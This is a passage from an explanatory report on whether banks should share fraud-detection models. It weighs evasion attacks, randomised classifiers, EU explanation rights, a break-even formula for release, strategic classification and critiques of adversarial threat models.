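Zoldi and Liu tested the swaps below the threshold by building a copy of Falcon from a million queries. Their simulated fraudster submitted frauds that the copy scored between 930 and 950, hoping the real model would score them below 950. Without swaps, 76% of these frauds got through, or 73% by value. With the largest number of swaps tested, 65% got through, or 60% by value. The copy was unusually good because they gave the attacker real card histories, which few criminals would have. The patent reports no test against an attacker who expects false scores and discards those that don't fit the scores of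 similar transactions.

Swaps below the threshold do nothing against a thief at a checkout, who sees only approvals and refusals. They are also hard to use in a service with many clients. If another bank refuses payments at 900, it would refuse a harmless grocery purchase falsely scored 945. The service could safely falsify only the scores below its strictest client's threshold.

### Randomising the decision

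Vorobeychik and Li studied a defender who has two classifiers and picks one at random for each input. Let Δ be the share of inputs on which the two disagree, and p the probability of using the first. The best single copy an attacker can make is then wrong on a share of inputs equal to

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

This is largest when p is one half. Now suppose the attacker designs an input to evade one of the classifiers. It passes whenever the defender uses that one, and otherwise with probability 1 − Δ. With p at one half, the attack succeeds with probability

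1 − Δ/2

If the two models disagree on 10% of payments, the attack works 95% of the time, compared with 100% against a single known model. The benefit of using two models shrinks as they become more accurate. Two models that are each wrong on 1% of payments can disagree on at most 2%, so the attack works at least 99% of the time.

In the analysis, using each model equally often is the best defense against attacks aimed at a particular model, however accurate each model is. Against indiscriminate attacks, which don't depend much on the model in use, it is usually best to use only the more accurate one. A fraudster who tailors purchases to one bank is closer to a targeted attacker, while a gang that tries the same purchase on thousands of stolen cards is closer to an indiscriminate one.

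The formula probably understates the benefit for fraud detection, because it assumes that the models disagree on a specially designed input only as often as on an ordinary one. When Carminati and colleagues altered records with gradient attacks, about 98% of the records fooled a neural network but only 16% fooled a random forest. A bank that chose between the two models at random would have accepted about 57% of them. Always using the forest would have stopped more, but only until the fraudster started designing attacks for it.

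The bank should choose a model at random once per card. If it chooses again for every attempt, a fraudster can resubmit a refused payment until it happens to reach the weaker model. Even with one choice per card, two customers with identical payments and histories may get different answers purely by chance.

### What the law requires a bank to explain

European law limits how far an institution can keep its reasons secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to explain more. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result. Neither a mathematical formula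 nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. An exact counterfactual explanation of this kind can reveal a whole linear model, but the court did not ask for the nearest input that the model would accept. A lender could say that lower debts would have led to approval, and roughly how much lower, without revealing a point on the model's decision boundary. People can ask only about decisions on their own data, so a fraudster would need a new identity for each explanation.

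If a company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. The ruling bars national laws that exclude such information as a general rule, as Austria's did.

It is less clear how this applies to fraud checks, because the right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A closed account would probably qualify, but a refused $40 purchase may not. Legislators can also restrict the right where necessary and proportionate, for example to protect other people's rights.

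*Article 79 Refusal of payment orders*, part of the EU payments directive now in force, requires a provider that refuses a payment to notify the customer and give the reasons "if possible", unless other law forbids it. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) impose the same duty in Britain. "If possible" seems to leave room for withholding details that would help a fraudster, but neither text says so.

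A new EU Payment Services Regulation will replace the directive. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament has tentatively scheduled its final vote for 14 December 2026, and the main fraud rules would apply from about the end of 2028. The final compromise text, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, requires providers to screen every payment before executing it and makes them liable for losses if they don't. It also forbids them to drop a customer solely because of information from other providers that they have not assessed themselves. During the negotiations, the Council of the EU's presidency proposed automating only the initial suspension of a suspicious payment, with notification and further assessment before a final decision.

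Fraudsters will learn more from some of the new notices than from a generic decline. According to Finologee, which sells software to banks, when the recipient's bank rejects an instant transfer on suspicion of fraud, it has ten seconds to notify the payer's bank. The payer's bank must then tell the payer that fraud-prevention measures were the reason. A fraudster testing transfers would therefore know that a fraud check rather than a technical error had stopped the payment, but not which feature had raised the score.

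## Deciding whether to release a shared model

Every fraud model reveals something to adversaries, even one that a single bank trains and keeps to itself. An institution deciding whether to release a model therefore has to consider what the release would newly allow an adversary to do. A dishonest employee can already study their own bank's model, but a consortium's model would also let them plan frauds against the other members. A thief at a checkout sees approvals and refusals whether or not the model is shared. The institution then has to weigh the added risk against the frauds that a shared model would stop and local models would miss.

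### A break-even calculation

Suppose that 60% of attempted frauds succeed when each bank uses its own model. Against a shared model only 40% succeed, because it recognises schemes that some of the banks had never seen. Fraudsters who hold a copy of the shared model, however, succeed 70% of the time. If q is the share of attempts that come from these fraudsters, the overall success rate is

40% × (1 − q) + 70% × q

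This equals 60% when q is two-thirds, so sharing helps unless more than two-thirds of attempts come from people who hold the model. If they succeed 90% of the time, the limit falls to 40%. In general,

break-even share = (L − S) / (H − S)

where L is the success rate against local models, S the success rate of outsiders against the shared model, and H the success rate of fraudsters who hold it.

The figures are invented, but a consortium can estimate all three rates before a release. It can run the same frauds against the local and shared models, then give its own testers the parameters and see how often they evade detection. It cannot measure q in advance, but it can judge whether q is likely to come near the limit.

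The formula treats all frauds as equally large. If holders of the model steal three times as much per fraud as others do, the 67% limit falls to 40% and the 40% limit falls to 18%.

The table shows how the limit changes with the query budget, the mutable features and the time between retrainings, starting from the case where holders succeed 90% of the time.

| Situation | Local models (L) | Shared model, outsiders (S) | Shared model, holders (H) | Break-even share |
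|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| Outsiders can afford many tests and learn equally from either kind of model | 70% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Outsiders' tests at one bank also work at the others | 60% | 55% | 90% | 14% |
| Fraudsters can change few of the features that matter | 60% | 40% | 55% | No limit |
| A stolen copy is current half the time and useless afterwards | 60% | 40% | 65% | 80% |
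| A stolen copy is current half the time and still gives 70% afterwards | 60% | 40% | 80% | 50% |

A larger query budget can raise or lower the limit. If outsiders can learn a lot by testing any model, a copy of the parameters tells them less that is new, which raises the limit. But they can reuse tests of a shared model at every bank that uses it, which lowers the limit. In the earlier example, the cheapest search for a spending limit took 45 payments and cost at most $44.50. Searching at thirteen banks with separate spending limits would take 585 payments and cost up to $578.50, but if all thirteen used the same spending limit, one search would be enough.

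The number of features an attacker can change limits insiders and outsiders alike. In the FRAUD-RLA experiments, Lunghi and colleagues found that an attacker who could not control the aggregated features did much worse against a random forest, but not against a neural network. When the attacker lost control of only the shop terminal's history, the success rate against the forest fell from 75% to 53%. If the success rate of attackers who have the model stays below 60%, sharing it reduces fraud no matter how many people have it.

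Retraining helps most when the fraudster has to steal or buy each copy. It doesn't protect against an insider at a member bank, who receives every new version. The last row of the table is probably more realistic than the one above it, because Carminati and colleagues' attacks using old transfers suggest that a new model often resembles the old one.

The calculation leaves out the false alarms a model causes and the records it exposes. A fall in fraud does not compensate a customer whose records leak, so the institution has to judge the privacy risk separately. The calculation also assumes that the number of fraud attempts stays the same, although an easier target may attract more fraudsters.

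### Whether secrecy protects a model

A common principle in computer security, "no security through obscurity", is that designers should assume attackers will learn how a system works and make it safe even then. On this view, a bank should judge a fraud model by how well it resists evasion by someone who has its parameters. A model that does this well loses little effectiveness when the bank releases it.

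Lunghi and colleagues argue that card fraud is a special case. They accept that a skilled attacker could in principle obtain any secret, for example by deceiving an employee. But they think such thefts are unlikely to happen on a large enough scale to pose a significant threat, and the parameters change over time. They therefore assume that fraudsters know how the system works in general, including how it computes its features, but not its parameters.

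This argument is stronger for one bank's model than for a consortium's. A thief who steals one bank's parameters has to start again at the next bank, whereas a consortium's parameters work at every member. A consortium's parameters can also be stolen from more places. If each of 13 members has a 2% chance of leaking its copy in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 23%, and any number of fraudsters can use a leaked copy.

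A leak can also happen without a skilled thief. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how a misconfigured server exposed source code and security credentials belonging to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Anyone who found them could have downloaded information about its models.

Cryptographers avoid the dispute by publishing the method and keeping only a key secret, which the owner can replace if it leaks. A bank can do something similar by adding private features or its own adjustments to a shared model, as in Kim and colleagues' personalised models. The secret part has to be hard to discover by testing, so a private threshold alone would be a poor choice.

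### Hidden rules and the people who adapt to them

Secrecy also affects honest people. Strategic classification is the study of settings where an institution chooses a decision rule and the people subject to it change their behaviour, as far as they find worthwhile, to get a better result.

Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone with a true score of at least 50. It knows applicants can raise their scores by up to ten points, for example by holding extra credit cards. If it publishes a threshold of 60, everyone between 50 and 60 raises their score to 60 and gets a loan, and nobody below 50 can reach the threshold.

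Now suppose the lender keeps the threshold secret and applicants guess it is 57. Those between 50 and 57 move up only to 57, and those between 57 and 60 do nothing because they think they are safe. The lender refuses them all, although they all qualify. If applicants guess 63 instead, those between 50 and 53 give up, and the lender refuses them too.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call this loss the price of opacity:

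price of opacity = error rate when people respond to their guess − error rate when people respond to the actual rule

They proved that the price is positive whenever

share of people affected > 2 × (error of the best possible rule + extra error of the lender's rule)

The people affected are those who would get a different result by responding to the actual rule than by responding to a guess. In the example with a guess of 57, they are everyone between 50 and 60, so a three-point error in the guess affects people across a ten-point range.

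The researchers tested the effect of keeping a lending rule secret, using 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper and simulated applicants who inferred the rule from decisions about other people. When applicants had seen few decisions, the lender's accuracy was about nine percentage points lower than with a published rule. The gap was still about four points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions. Applicants with few contacts would suffer most, because they see the fewest decisions.

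The labels in this experiment were the platform's own risk grades, not actual defaults, and no real applicants changed their behaviour. Keeping the model secret can also help the lender. In one artificial population, it reduced errors no matter how many decisions the applicants had seen.

The paper also shows that everyone whose result depends on knowing the rule is approved if the rule is public and refused if it is secret. Refusing a qualified borrower is unjust, but refusing a fraudster is what the bank wants. Cardholders rarely plan their shopping around a fraud model, so nearly everyone who would use a published payment rule is a fraudster. The theory therefore supports publishing the rules for lending decisions and keeping those for payment screening secret. Loan fraud falls in between because honest and dishonest applicants adjust the same answers on the same form.

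*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) shows that a decision-maker needs randomness against an adversary who chooses which people appear, but does better with transparency towards people who only respond to the rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) covers rules that change over time, where people respond to a weighted average of past rules. Hiding the current rule can multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ sets the weighting, which is a factor of ten when γ is 0.9. This is a worst-case bound, so the usual increase in mistakes may be much smaller.

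*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) earlier proposed the opposite measure, the price of transparency, which compares results under a public rule with the best results possible if nobody gamed the system. The two measures use different baselines, so both can be positive for the same rule.

*Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification* (Barsotti, Koçer and Santos, 2022) simulates a bank that gives rejected applicants feedback. Each of 100 applicants had a true value, such as income, and a declared one. They could raise the true value or lie about it, which was easier. With exact feedback, applicants slightly below the threshold lied just enough to pass. With vague feedback, some overestimated the threshold and gave up, while others lied too little, so fewer unqualified applicants passed.

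Exact feedback did no harm when the bank was good at detecting lies. In the simulation,

chance of detection = (size of the lie)^(1/φ)

where the size runs from 0 to 1 and φ measures how effective detection is. The bank catches a lie of 0.3 about 3% of the time when φ is one-third, 30% when it is 1 and 67% when it is 3. Releasing a model should therefore be less dangerous if the bank can check the inputs against its own records. The simulation assumes that the bank does not retrain between giving the feedback and deciding again.

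### Whether the assumed attackers are realistic

Much of the evidence on evasion comes from attackers who have the parameters or can test a model as often as they like. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for such attackers in practice and found none in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. They also examined phishing pages that had left a security company's detector uncertain, about 9,000 in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the training data. Others used old tricks such as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

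In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. This suggests that query counts leave out a large part of what an attack requires, namely human skill and time. Researchers found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and only three of them gave a cost in dollars.

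The phishing sample included only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have missed any page that a skilled attacker had made look safe to the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove their claim about real attackers.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs, as an evasion attack with known parameters requires. About 36.5% allowed outsiders no queries, 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, and 15.5% allowed unlimited queries. Most of the evasion attacks the paper compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. The paper still concluded that all six attacks it studied were possible against some real systems.

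Only 4.8% of these respondents worked in finance or insurance. The 4.1% figure also excludes access by employees and clients, so it is weak evidence about consortium members, who have the model by design.

Eykholt and colleagues criticise a published attack on a hospital system that detects improper access to patient records. The attack assumes a nurse or doctor who has the detector's parameters and knows at least 30% of the week's access requests, about 24,700. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 in a week. The researchers argue that tests like this ignore the safeguards around the model, such as passwords, monitoring and limits on use, and so require defences to be almost perfect.

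Work on network intrusion detectors contains similar criticism. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see such a detector's gradients and that it is not designed to answer their queries. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) says that earlier reviews of these attacks overlooked how deployed models change. Payment systems differ in that anyone with a card can submit a payment and see the result.

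Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, conclude that most companies should not pay for a hardened model. If all errors cost the same, and an ordinary model loses to every attack, hardening is worthwhile only if

accuracy lost < ordinary accuracy × share of inputs that are attacks

If the original model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. But the researchers say that attackers are more likely to target fraud models than internal ones, and that a successful attack can cost far more than an ordinary error. If it costs ten times as much, their cost equation allows accuracy to fall by 8.7 percentage points instead of 0.95. Accuracy is also a poor measure when fraud is rare, so a bank would have to redo the calculation using missed frauds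 and false alarms.

The usual reply to these critics is that a worst-case test puts an upper limit on the risk from weaker attackers. If a model withstands an attacker who has the parameters and unlimited time, it should withstand a thief with three stolen cards. Eykholt and colleagues quote Anish Athalye and colleagues, who wrote that it is "not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially". *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that attackers who do not compute gradients can also search by trial and error.

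A test of how easily a shared model can be evaded is reliable only if it uses a strong attack. On the loan data in Djilani and colleagues' experiments, attacks transferred from a neural network fooled a random forest more often than direct attacks did, so a consortium that ran only the direct attacks would have underestimated the danger.

Much of this disagreement disappears when the decision is whether to release a model. The critics' main objection is that real attackers rarely have the parameters, but publishing a model gives the parameters to everyone. The worst-case test then describes the actual situation, while tests that allow few queries and penalize refusals remain the better guide for a model that attackers can reach only through a checkout. Lunghi and colleagues warn that a bank that underestimates attackers is exposed to the next effective attack, while one that overestimates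 them continually faces false alarms and misses ordinary frauds. They consider it an open question how many cards an attacker would need to pose a realistic threat.

### The five forms of sharing compared

Each cell in the table lists, in order, the adversary's access, the budget that limits them most, and the main leak. The coordinator is whoever runs the joint training or the service.

| Form of sharing | Outside fraudster | Insider at a member or client | Competitor | Curious coordinator |
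|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published parameters | White-box; change budget; decision boundary | White-box; change budget; decision boundary | White-box; no effective limit; publisher's fraud rate | No coordinator |
| Consortium model | Label-only; query budget; decision boundary | White-box; change budget; decision boundary at every member | White-box; no effective limit; rivals' fraud rates | All records, if members pool them; no limit; customers' payments |
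| Federated training | Label-only; query budget; decision boundary | White-box in every round; change budget; decision boundary at every member | White-box in every round; no effective limit; rivals' fraud rates | Members' updates; privacy budget; training records |
| Scoring service | Label-only; query budget; decision boundary | Scores; query budget; a copy of the model | Scores; query budget; a copy of the model | Every payment sent for scoring; no limit; clients' business |
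| Shared alerts without a model | No model access; number of accounts; whether an account is flagged | Alerts; limit on lookups; who is under suspicion | Alerts; limit on lookups; rivals' problem customers | All alerts and lookups; no limit; who is under suspicion |

"No effective limit" appears under competitors because a privacy budget hardly hides totals such as a fraud rate. The budget still matters if a member tries to recover other members' records.

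Publishing a consortium model's parameters mostly helps outside fraudsters, who go from label-only to white-box access, since insiders already had the parameters. A consortium worried mainly about dishonest employees therefore gains more from a scoring service, which doesn't give members the parameters, than from a stricter contract. But the service's operator sees every payment that clients submit.

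The forms of release also differ in how easily an institution can reverse them. An operator can close a client's account with a scoring service, and a consortium can stop sending new versions to a member that leaked one, but nobody can recall published parameters. An institution that is unsure how many fraudsters would use its model could start with a scoring service and release the parameters to members only if tests with full access show a margin. Publication would need a larger margin, because only fraudsters' skills would then limit the share of attempts made by people who hold the model.
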